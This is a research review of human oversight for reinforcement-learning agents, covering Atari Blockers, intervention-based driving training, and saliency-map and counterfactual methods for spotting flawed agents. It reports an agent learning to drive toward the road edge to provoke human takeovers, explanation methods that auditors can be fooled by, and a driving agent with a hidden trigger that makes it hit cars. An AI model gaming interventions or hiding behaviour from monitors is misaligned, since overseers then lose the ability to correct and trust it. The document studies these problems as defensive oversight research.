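While the agent was still learning, making it always take its most probable move increased its attempts at catastrophic moves, which suggests that random choice was not the cause. Switching off learning reduced the attempts, whether or not the agent always took its most probable move.

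The likely explanation is catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic" refers to the loss of earlier learning, not to the forbidden moves. An agent that has learned to stay out of the strip no longer receives penalties for entering it. Its network keeps changing in response to other events, and because the same weights serve many purposes, those changes can gradually undo what it learned about the strip. In a normal agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of a forbidden move continued to swing between one in a billion and three in ten. When the probability rises, the agent eventually makes the move, receives the penalty and learns to avoid it again.

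Switching off learning would solve the problem in Pong, where the agent has nothing left to learn, but it wouldn't help an agent that has to keep adapting. The results also don't show how often larger models forget a prohibition in this way.

### The cost in human time

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the time a person must spend watching before a Blocker can take over:

C = t × ρ × N

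Here t is the average time the person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so the total was 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of the person's time.

Oversight took little human time only because the agent was bad at the task. At first the agent often moved towards the forbidden strip, so one observation in 166 was useful. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to stay away, and only about one in 100,000 was useful. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, perhaps because it had trained on a similar game, teaching the Blocker to recognise a strip at the bottom of the screen would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or more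 than a year of full-time work.

The researchers point out that overseeing better agents can require more human labour, because these agents quickly stop producing the examples that a Blocker needs. Agents that learn faster help only if they also encounter all the different kinds of danger early. A careful agent might still need a Blocker, since good behaviour in one game doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the next.

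Oversight also takes more human labour when dangers are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms, and a natural choice of catastrophe to block would be walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the agents of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them. Judging every frame at the pace of the Pong experiment would take about two and a half years without a break. Even in Road Runner, watching until the agent reached the second level would have multiplied the labour by orders of magnitude. They concluded that their method as built would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more varied worlds.

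### Getting more from each hour of watching

The paper ends with a list of possible remedies, and later researchers have tried most of them. The formula is useful for judging what they achieved, because each remedy has to reduce the number of examples, the wait between examples, or the share of time a person must be present.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to train a good Blocker from fewer labels. Their agent first learned to predict the results of its actions and used the predictions to plan, which exposed the Blocker to a better range of situations. A person blocked moves for only the first 1,000 steps. In a grid of 16 squares, the agent then reached a forbidden square 7 times in training, compared with 54 for a conventional agent with a Blocker. In a slightly larger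 island world, it fell into water 22 times, compared with 157 for the conventional agent.

Those are large reductions, but in very simple worlds, and neither count reached zero. In the island world, the Blocker caught every dangerous move in a separate set of test examples, yet the agent still ended up in the water 22 times. As Road Runner had already shown, a perfect test result is evidence only about situations like those tested.

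In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had people judge imagined dangers instead of waiting for rare ones to occur. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena and, in one version, avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each while trying to stay safe. A network learned from the recordings to predict what the screen would show after any sequence of moves. The program then generated clips of hypothetical events, some chosen because the current reward model gave them very high or very low scores. A contractor spent another ten hours rating these clips, and the agent used the ratings to plan its moves.

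This took 170 hours of human work in total, far more than the four and a half hours for Pong. But it led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls off the cliff edge during training than conventional training, in which even the best agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. All of the falls with this method were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The resulting agent was less capable, collecting two of the three apples on average, while the conventional one collected all three.

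This approach should handle rare dangers better than live blocking, since nobody has to wait for the agent to encounter them. It requires people who can explore safely, and situations that look dangerous before it is too late. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where there is almost no visible warning before the cup breaks.

Researchers working on simulated driving have concentrated on learning more from each intervention. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), a person at a steering wheel took over whenever the agent was about to do something dangerous or pointless. The agent learned from both the takeover itself and what the person did. Training lasted about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. There were about 30 safety violations in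 training, compared with nearly 2,800 for the conventional method that ended up driving about equally well.

An agent that learns from takeovers can learn to provoke them. When Li and colleagues removed the part of the training that discouraged interventions, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road, because the person then took the wheel and drove well. When they used a flat penalty for every takeover instead of one based on how much the agent's action differed from the person's, the agent learned not to move at all. They suspect this happened because people react a little late, so the penalty can fall when the agent is already correcting its mistake. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem because their game paused for the overseer.

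In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) drew the car's predicted path on the screen so that the person no longer had to guess where it was heading. They applied each correction to the next few predicted positions as well as the current one. After 12 minutes of training, in which a person drove for 2,900 of 10,000 steps, the agent completed 76% of its test drives. The best competing method with the same number of steps completed 46%, and human drivers completed 95%. The person still had to watch the screen throughout training.

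The driving studies use a looser safety standard than the Atari study. They don't produce a Blocker, so the protection ends when the person leaves, and the agent that Li and colleagues trained still averaged 0.79 safety violations per test drive. The studies show that people can teach an agent quickly by intervening, but not that this prevents every catastrophe.

### Asking for help instead of being watched

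Saunders and colleagues suggested that a person could take breaks if the agent, or a program attached to it, reliably called for help before anything went wrong. They required that the program never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, found that it matters a great deal how soon a catastrophe follows the action that causes it. In small grid mazes, where the agent can step into lava in one move, a Blocker that had learned from the agent's own simulated accidents reduced catastrophes in new mazes. Combining the decisions of five agents also helped in the mazes, but it made no significant difference in CoinRun, a running and jumping game in which the agent may jump and land in lava several steps later, with no way to change course in the air.

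The five agents' estimates of how well things were going, and how much those estimates differed, helped predict catastrophes in CoinRun. The predictions were much better one step ahead than ten steps ahead. This limits their use to a person on call, because the agent is already falling one step before it reaches the lava. Saunders and colleagues left out catastrophes that can't be avoided at the last moment, and this result is some evidence that leaving them out made the problem considerably easier.

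*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a more recent method, which trains the agent to predict when an expert would step in. An expert watched the first two drives, and after that the agent decided when to ask for help. With about 1,900 steps of expert help, the agent completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 84% for the expert. However, the expert was another trained network, which was available instantly and never lost track of the traffic. A person called away from another task would first have to work out what was happening. No people took part, so the saving in human attention is a projection.

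Blocking also has a theoretical limit, because small risks at each step compound over a long task. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats the chance of getting through a whole task as the product of the chances of getting through each step. An agent with a 99.99% chance of surviving each step, the per-frame rate the better Road Runner Blocker achieved, has only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

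They proved that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class simple enough to learn. In that case, the agent can ask less and less often while becoming nearly as safe as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this with a rule that Saunders and colleagues had proposed informally, in which the agent acts alone in situations close to ones the mentor has already dealt with and asks for help in all others. In practice, it is difficult to judge which situations are close enough. In Road Runner, for example, the top right corner was only a short run from places that the Blocker handled well.

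### Replacing the person with a general-purpose model

Doing without human labels would save the most human labor. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a picture matches a written description, to compare images from driving simulators with captions describing safe and dangerous scenes. The scores served as an extra training signal. They counted a drive as catastrophic if its collision cost was more than four times the permitted budget. In the setting with the heaviest traffic and the largest map, catastrophic drives fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, though part of the improvement may have come from cars that hardly moved. In the easiest setting, catastrophic drives rose from 14.0% to 32.7%.

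In a racing simulator, they found no sign that the scores predicted collisions. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, then examined a related score more closely, using agents that had never trained on that score. It dropped about 20 steps before a crash, but the drop was larger when obstacles were far away than when they were near, and rewriting the "safe" captions to mean the opposite barely changed it. The score seems to have measured mainly how much the picture looked like a racing car on a track, which would explain the drop, since a car about to crash has often begun to point the wrong way.

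The result applies to CLIP and may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026. But it shows that a lower crash rate does not prove that an automatic overseer recognises danger. In a further driving test, Tetteh and Fleming replaced the changing confidence score with a constant, and the catastrophe rate stayed about as low.

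## Saliency maps in Breakout and Amidar, and the experiments that tested them

Like the driving score that Tetteh and Fleming examined, a game agent can appear to work while relying on something an overseer would never think of. Researchers use saliency maps to find such cases, and Saulières notes that most experiments with the maps have used Atari games.

### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

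Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of a single frame, give the altered frame to the agent's network, and measure how much the network's outputs change. They then restore the patch and repeat the process with the next one. If blurring the ball changes the outputs much more than blurring an empty corner does, the ball appears much brighter on the saliency map.

They chose a blur because it makes the position of an object uncertain while adding little to the picture. Covering the patch with a grey square would also hide the object, but the network might react to the square's colour and edges.

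The formula for the patch centred on position (i, j) is:

S(i, j) = ½ Σ [u(a) − u′(a)]²

Here u(a) is the network's raw score for action a on the original frame, before the network converts the scores into probabilities, and u′(a) is the score on the blurred frame. The formula squares the change in each action's score, adds up the squares and halves the total.

Suppose the raw scores for left, stay and right are 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1, the saliency of that patch is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If blurring a corner changes only the last score, from 0 to 0.1, the saliency is 0.005.

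The agents received frames of 80 by 80 pixels, and the researchers blurred around every fifth pixel in each direction, for a total of 256 blurs per frame. They made a second map the same way from the agent's estimate of how promising the situation was. They laid both maps over videos of play, with blue for the choice of action and red for the estimate.

The videos suggested that the agents used several strategies. In Space Invaders, the agent seemed to aim at individual aliens. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a good player digs a tunnel through the wall so that the ball scores repeatedly from behind it. The red map lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for about 70 frames, which the researchers interpreted as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". They also concluded from these maps that the Pong agent had overfitted to its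 opponent.

### Agents that read the answer from the top of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues tested the saliency maps on agents with a known flaw. They trained agents to copy an expert's moves in three games, with "hint pixels" added to the screen. The pixels encoded the expert's move for one group but were random for a control group, which had to use the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as the human benchmark, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games.

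They then surveyed 31 students. Each student watched videos of a hint-reading agent and a normal agent playing Breakout, answered questions, watched the same videos with saliency maps added, and answered again. The table shows which agent the students thought had the more robust strategy, with student counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Answer | Video alone | Video with saliency maps |
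|---|---|---|
| Normal agent (correct) | 35.5% (11) | 58.1% (18) |
| Hint-reading agent | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

All the students saw the maps second, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice. A second look may have helped by itself, and being asked the same question again after a new display may have suggested to some students that their first answer was wrong. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the rise of about 23 percentage points came from the maps.

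The survey was also small, and the paper reports no significance test and only the totals, not how many students switched each way. If seven students switched to the normal agent and none switched away, a split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 64 times. If ten switched to it and three switched away, it would happen about once in 11.

Judging by the students' other answers, the order probably doesn't explain everything. Without the maps, 67.7% thought the hint-reading agent mainly used the ball. With the maps, 67.7% said it used the hint pixels, and students who changed their minds generally said it was because the agent was watching "the green dots". Rewatching a plain video is unlikely to have given them that idea, so the maps probably helped, though by an unknown amount.

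When shown the saliency maps, 21 students identified the hint pixels but only 18 chose the normal agent as more robust, so at least three saw what the flawed agent was using and still did not choose the normal one. The students also had an easier task than most overseers because they could compare a flawed agent with a sound one.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that the original paper verified its maps only for the planted hint pixels. The explanations of aiming and tunnelling had no such check.

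It was normal in the field to interpret saliency maps without further experiments. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about how a game agent behaves. These papers made 46 claims, 40 of which offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three claims had any further experimental support, and none of the three was among the eight made by Greydanus and colleagues.

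A claim made without an experiment may still be true, but some of the 46 claims would be hard to test. For example, one paper said that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong.

The checks in the three exceptions took little work. In one paper, maps suggested that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised positions, so the researchers put an extra pellet beside its usual path, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, they turned a formation of aliens upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In another paper, images suggested that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air. The researchers watched several more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

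### Why moving the tunnel tests more than blurring it

A game program keeps a record of where everything is and draws each frame from that record. Blurring changes the frame after it is drawn, producing a picture that could never occur in the game. The network never trained on such pictures, so its response may reveal little about how it plays normally.

Even if an agent responded reliably to blurring the gap in a Breakout wall, the reason would be ambiguous. The gap is a tunnel, but it is also the left-hand end of the wall and a dark area at a particular place on the screen, and blurring disturbs all of these at once. Researchers can separate these possibilities by moving the tunnel instead. An agent should respond to the tunnel in its new position if it has learned about tunnels, but not if it has learned about a place on the screen.

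Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state before the program draws the frame. An edit has to leave the concept being tested intact. Mirroring the wall preserves the tunnel, for example, whereas moving the player to a random spot would change many things at once. They trained their own agents and examined three kinds of saliency map: maps made by blurring, maps based on how sensitive the outputs are to tiny changes in each pixel, and object maps, a method from *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) that masks one whole object at a time.

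In Breakout, the tunnel was bright on the agent's original saliency map, which seemed to support the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. The researchers then shifted the wall sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the left, but the original pattern did not reappear around the tunnel.

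This is good evidence that a bright tunnel in a saliency map doesn't prove the agent learned a general strategy. The agent may still value a tunnel in the place where it usually digs one. The experiment measured only the saliency after each shift, not whether the agent sent the ball towards the moved tunnel. It also used a different agent from the one that first prompted the tunnelling claim, so it doesn't settle what the original agent had learned.

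In Amidar, the player travels along a network of paths while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, even though the score has no effect on the game. One possible explanation is that the agent had memorised a route and used the score to track how far along it was.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, held it fixed, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. Each change affected the agent's total reward over 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early, and some did more damage than others. The saliency of the score hardly differed from normal.

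The saliency map therefore correctly showed that the score mattered, which few people would have guessed. But it looked much the same whether the agent was succeeding or failing, so an overseer could not have used it to tell how the agent used the score.

The researchers also checked whether changes in reward were correlated with changes in saliency. For the object maps, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the main text, they describe all but one as statistically insignificant, but the appendix lists very small p-values for three of the four. Either way, the correlations are weak support for the maps, since even the strongest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

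In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed brighter on the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. The researchers recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved enemies closer or farther away to see whether their saliency changed. They concluded that distance had no substantial effect on saliency.

The appendix, however, reports that on the blurring maps all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship disappeared for four of the five and was very weak for the other. So the people who thought they saw a pattern in the videos may have seen a real one, but distance was probably not the main cause, which blurring more frames would not have revealed.

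### Using maps to decide what to test

Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps for exploring an agent's behaviour, as long as other evidence confirms the explanation. The hint-pixel experiment strongly supports this use, because the maps showed a difference that the researchers could not see in the agents' play.

Saliency maps also helped Greydanus and colleagues investigate Ms. Pacman agents that played badly. Several partly trained agents seemed to track the changing look of the corridors as the dots disappeared, rather than the ghosts. This led the researchers to inspect the reward, and they found that it was zero, not negative, when a ghost caught the agent. The reward is easy to check without a map, and the researchers did not test whether adding a penalty would have fixed the agents.

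Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) make the best recent case for the maps in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up the saliency of each object over 50 screens, then changed the game to see whether the totals predicted anything. They trained Breakout agents with four algorithms. By the end of training, about 60% of the saliency was on the bricks for deep Q-networks and a related algorithm, compared with about 20% for the other two.

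They then changed the colour of the bricks. The agents with high brick saliency nearly failed completely at points in their training, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other ways of making the maps, including blurring, also showed the high brick saliency.

In a custom version of Pong, the researchers added a second ball that gave the agent no reward. The maps showed that the agents still gave this ball some weight, and they sometimes went for it when they could reach only one of the two balls.

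These tests provide stronger evidence than inspecting a few frames, because they compare a prediction with what the agent does. However, the Breakout result compares two algorithms with two others, and the two pairs differ in more than their use of the bricks. The method also requires researchers to list the relevant objects in advance. If nobody had thought to list the hint pixels, their saliency would not have counted towards any object.

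### Whether a map reflects the agent's choice

The blurring formula can give a high saliency to a patch that has no effect on the agent's probabilities, because it adds up the changes for every action. In the earlier example, suppose blurring some patch lowers all three raw scores by 1. The agent's probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. Yet the formula gives that patch a saliency of 1.5, more than it gives the ball.

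Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, illustrate a similar problem with chess. Taking White's queen off the board makes nearly every move worse, so the older methods highlight the queen even when she has nothing to do with the move the program chose. Their alternative, SARFA, combines two quantities:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Δp measures how much the relative value of the chosen move falls when a feature is altered. K is close to 1 if the alteration barely changes the other moves' values relative to one another, and it falls toward 0 as that change grows. A feature gets a high score only if both Δp and K are high, which means the feature matters specifically to the chosen move.

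Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found evidence that the weakness matters in Atari games. They replaced the learned weights of four agents with random numbers, starting with the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the choice of action. A faithful map should change greatly when that layer is randomized, but the blurring maps changed relatively little. Scoring only the chosen action greatly improved the blurring maps.

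The researchers also hid the whole screen and uncovered the most salient pixels first, to see how quickly the agent's original output returned. No method did well on every version of this test. SARFA was best at finding what mattered to the agent's choice of action, while a method that covers patches with a plain colour was best at finding what mattered to its estimate of the situation. The results depended heavily on how the screen was hidden. When the researchers hid it with random noise and measured the preference for the chosen action, randomly generated maps slightly outperformed all the standard methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

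A saliency map can also look sensible when the network has learned nothing. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared saliency maps made by blurring parts of the screen in six games with a model of where expert human players look. Maps from untrained networks correlated slightly with human gaze, at 0.17, because these networks already react to conspicuous shapes. Training raised the correlation to 0.32, and the increase closely followed the rise in game scores. The maps therefore reflect something that agents learn, but a bright spot on an important object is weak evidence of learning by itself.

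*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) addressed the problem of unrealistic pictures by training the agent on altered inputs. The agent learned Connect Four with the colours of up to half the pieces hidden, so boards with hidden colours were familiar to it. When the agent completes a line of four, it plausibly relied on the other three pieces in the line. One saliency method that used only boards like those in its training identified at least two of these three pieces in at least 75% of the positions tested.

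This made the agent play worse. It won 66% of its games against a standard search program, while an agent trained on full boards won 94%. Wäldchen and colleagues also warn that a developer can hide what a network relies on from an outside auditor, by training it to behave normally on real inputs and differently on the altered ones that explanation methods use. Other researchers have demonstrated this against several kinds of saliency map.

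Maier and colleagues have begun building a system for checking explanations against a fully known mechanism. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that saliency methods can trace any pixel back to the program and memory that produced it. Their version matches the original on 64 games, and they have shown that such tracing is feasible. However, the known mechanism is the console's, so a method that passed tests on it could still fail on an agent's neural network.

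### Whether the maps help people

A faithful map helps an overseer only if people can interpret it. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, participants watched clips of Pacman and judged whether a set of object maps belonged to the clip. They were right in 56.5% of the first half of the trials and 65.5% of the second. People evidently improve with practice, but the task tested only whether they can connect a map to a scene.

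Unlike the hint-pixel survey, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared separate groups. It divided 124 people with no background in AI into four groups, who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the types of reward the agent expected, and one saw both the maps and the bars. Afterwards, participants described how the agent made decisions.

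People who saw the maps gave somewhat better descriptions than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The bars had a clearer effect (p = 0.012), and the group with both did better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). No group got better at predicting the agent's next move over 14 decisions. In three of those decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. These maps came from meaningful changes, such as turning a friendly object into an enemy, so unrealistic blurring can't explain the modest results.

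A poor saliency map may be worse than none. Puri and colleagues gave 40 fairly strong chess players a set of puzzles, some with maps for the move chosen by Stockfish, a leading chess program. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 41% with maps based on the formula from Greydanus and colleagues, and 72% with SARFA. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the paper's text calls another method marginally better than no map but reports an accuracy of only 25% for it. The maps also served as hints towards a correct move, whereas an overseer has to decide whether the agent's move was correct.

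The closest test of that task used image classifiers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some models to identify dog breeds properly and others to rely on a planted cue. They asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend each model. Only some participants knew that there might be planted cues.

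The median rating for the flawed models was 4 with no explanation and 3 with saliency maps, whether or not participants who saw the maps had been told about the cues. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the flawed models. In separate measurements, the maps tended to highlight the cue even in models that did not rely on it, which could cause false alarms.

Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps could confirm that a model relied on a visible cue if someone already suspected this and chose images that contained the cue. In the Breakout survey, the hint pixels appeared in every frame, so the students did not have to know what to look for or when. If a cue appears only occasionally, an overseer could inspect many accurate maps without seeing it highlighted.

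## Finding the faulty agent in Space Invaders

A saliency map marks the parts of the screen that affect an agent, but it does not show what the agent would do if those parts looked different. Atrey and colleagues edited the game to test this, while Olson and colleagues trained a neural network to draw the edited screen. Given a Space Invaders frame in which the agent moves right, the network draws a similar frame in which the agent would supposedly shoot. Olson and colleagues then tested whether people could use these pairs of frames to identify an agent that could not see its own ship.

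Few researchers have tried this kind of explanation. Saulières found only five methods that use counterfactual states, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactuals to these agents only in simplified settings, such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### How a network draws a counterfactual state

The method starts with a trained agent and a large record of its play. In *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), an early version of the work, Olson, Neal and colleagues ran each agent for 40 million steps and made it act at random about a fifth of the time to vary the frames.

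Three networks then train together on these frames. An encoder compresses each frame into a short code, which was 16 numbers in the early version. A generator learns to redraw the frame from the code and the agent's probabilities for each action. A discriminator learns to predict those probabilities from the code alone, while the encoder learns to make the discriminator's predictions fail.

The discriminator forces the encoder to leave out of the code anything that would reveal the agent's choice. If the ship's position helps predict whether the agent will shoot, the encoder has to drop it, and the generator can recover it only from the action probabilities. Features unrelated to the choice can stay in the code. So when the researchers combine the original code with different action probabilities, the generator changes the features related to the action and redraws the rest as they were.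 Without the discriminator, the code would contain the whole picture, so the generator would learn to ignore the probabilities.

The researchers also need suitable new probabilities. Giving the desired action a probability of 100% can produce an unrealistic picture, because the agent is rarely that certain. They start instead from the agent's internal summary of the frame, which is the set of numbers from which it computes its action probabilities. A further network compresses this summary to a point z₀, in a space where nearby points should also correspond to realistic summaries. The program then searches for the point z that minimises:

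‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the desired action at z. The first part grows as z moves away from the original, and the second falls as the desired action becomes more likely. Raising p from 10% to 90% lowers the second part from −0.11 to −2.30, so moving z to get there is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 2.2 to the squared distance. The program converts the best z back into action probabilities, and the generator uses them to draw the new screen.

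### Why a small change is more informative

If only the ship has moved between two frames, its position is the obvious explanation for a change in the agent's action. Real frames rarely allow such a clean comparison. Even the most similar frame on which the agent acted differently may show the aliens, the shots and the ship all in new places, and then nobody can tell which difference changed the agent's choice.

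*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) compared small changes with real examples in a different kind of game. Participants tried to grow a herd of aliens by feeding them combinations of five plants. After every second round, the game showed them a choice that would have worked better. One group saw the smallest change that would have helped, while the other saw only combinations from the training data of the model behind the game.

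The researchers expected the real examples to help more, but among the 74 people whose data they kept, those who saw the smallest changes had significantly larger herds in the last two of the 12 rounds. They were no better at naming the plants that mattered. The experiment is good evidence that seeing small changes helps people make better choices, but it doesn't show that it helps them say what a system depends on, which is closer to what an overseer looking for a flaw has to do.

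A change can also be too small for a person to see. Neural networks sometimes respond to such changes, but a counterfactual state that relied on one would explain nothing. The generator is meant to draw visible changes that could occur in the game. In the 2019 study, 30 participants rated its Space Invaders screens 4.0 out of 6 for realism, compared with 5.0 for real frames and 1.9 for screens from a simpler generator.

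The pictures still had faults. One Seaquest screen contained two submarines, and Saulières describes a Ms. Pacman screen that was missing the main character. Small objects such as shots tended to disappear. This would be a serious problem if the agent's flaw involved shots, because they might disappear for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent.

### A flaw that does not show in play

The 2019 study also asked participants to rate how well they understood the agent, both before and after seeing 10 counterfactual states. Ratings rose for 15 people, fell for eight and stayed the same for seven, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Even a clear rise would have shown only that people felt they understood the agent better. Olson and colleagues acknowledged that an objective measure would be preferable, and the later experiment provided one by giving participants a faulty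 agent to find.

Designing the fault was difficult. The researchers tried agents that could not see half of the screen and agents that could not see bullets, but anyone who watched either kind play could have found the fault without an explanation. The researchers would therefore have learned nothing about counterfactual states from the experiment.

Hiding the agent's own ship worked because it barely changed the score or the visible play. This is surprising, since a person who couldn't see the ship would struggle to aim or dodge. But the agent could still see the aliens and its own shots, and the shots start from the ship, so it probably had indirect evidence of where the ship was.

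The researchers rejected flaws that people could spot by watching and kept one that people mostly missed. This left plenty of room for improvement, which makes the benefit of an explanation look as large as possible. The experiment can show that counterfactual states reveal some flaws that people miss when they just watch the agent play, but not how common such flaws are. A fault that barely affects the score does little harm in the game, although it could matter if the game changed.

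A flaw can also stay hidden because it appears only under certain conditions. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes simulated driving agents that behave normally until a trigger event, after which one of them tries to hit other cars. Participants had to identify the trigger. Such a flaw is arguably closer to a dangerous fault in a real system, because it does great harm when it appears but may not show up in a short sample of driving.

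### What sixty people found

Olson and colleagues recruited 60 people who were not experts in machine learning and split them into two groups of 30. Participants played Space Invaders for five minutes, watched two videos of the agents playing, and said which agent they thought was faulty. They then studied 20 screens with explanations and answered again. The explanations were counterfactual states for one group and, for the other, the nearest real frame on which the agent had taken a different action.

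The table shows the results, with numbers of people calculated from the published percentages.

| Explanation | Found the faulty agent from the videos | Found it after the explanations | Also diagnosed the exact flaw after the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual states | 57% (17) | 90% (27) | 60% (18) |
| Nearest real frames | 63% (19) | 47% (14) | 17% (5) |

From the videos alone, 36 of the 60 participants chose correctly, compared with the 30 expected from guessing. Guessing would produce a result at least that good about one time in 13, so the flaw was close to invisible, as the researchers intended. Nobody in the counterfactual group identified the exact flaw at this stage.

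The paper gives conflicting p-values, so the numbers of people are a safer guide. If the two kinds of explanation were equally useful, a gap as large as 27 against 14 would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The improvement within the counterfactual group is also convincing. At least 10 people must have switched to the right answer. In the least favourable case, 13 switched to it and three switched away, and a split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 47 times.

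This is much stronger evidence than the Breakout survey by Greydanus and colleagues, which had no comparison group. Here both groups answered twice but only one improved, so a second chance to answer can't by itself explain the result.

The real frames did not help, but there is little reason to think they misled people, since the fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant. Participants had to choose one of two agents and one of four flaws, so someone guessing had a 12.5% chance of getting both right. If 30 people all guessed, five or more would get both right about one time in three.

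In the counterfactual group, nine people chose the right agent but not the right flaw. Some of the 18 correct diagnoses were probably lucky guesses. If everyone who found the agent either understood the flaw or picked one of the four flaws at random, about 15 people understood it. That is half the group, which is still impressive for beginners, none of whom had diagnosed the fault from the videos.

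### What the altered screens revealed

Olson's method never checks whether the agent would act differently on the generated screen. *GANterfactual-RL*, which Olson co-authored, ran this check on the same two Space Invaders agents. The normal agent took the intended action on 18% of the generated screens and the flawed agent on 17%. An agent choosing at random among the game's six actions would take the intended one about 17% of the time.

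The test may have been somewhat harsh because it gave the agents one still picture repeated four times, whereas they normally receive four successive frames, which show movement. But the researchers' newer method succeeded on 70% of screens for the normal agent and 53% for the flawed one under the same conditions, so the repeated picture can't explain most of the failures.

Participants therefore found the faulty agent with the help of screens that usually did not have the effect stated in their captions. The normal agent's choices depended on its ship's position, so the generator moved the ship when it changed the action. On the flawed agent's screens, other objects moved but the ship never did. *GANterfactual-RL* points out that seeing that one object never changed was enough to reveal the flaw. Participants did not need to know how the ship would have to move for the agent to choose another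 action.

The experiment is good evidence that people can use altered screens to spot an object that an agent ignores. It is much weaker evidence that they can learn how an agent uses what it does see, which a later comparison of Ms. Pacman agents tested. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) provides some evidence that altered situations have broader uses. In that study, a program generated an earlier situation that would have led the agent to take the action the user expected. This significantly improved people's ability to identify what in the environment had caused the agent to fail.

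### Conditions that made the task easier

Participants knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty, so they could look for any difference between the screens, such as one ship moving while the other stayed still. An overseer watching a single agent would have to decide whether a motionless ship is a warning sign. Every pair also included a faulty agent, so the design could not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when most agents are sound.

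Adebayo and colleagues found that knowing about possible flaws can be crucial. In their study of image classifiers, none of three kinds of explanation worked for people who had not been warned about planted cues. Among people who had been warned, only one kind worked, and only for visible cues. That kind measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has named in advance.

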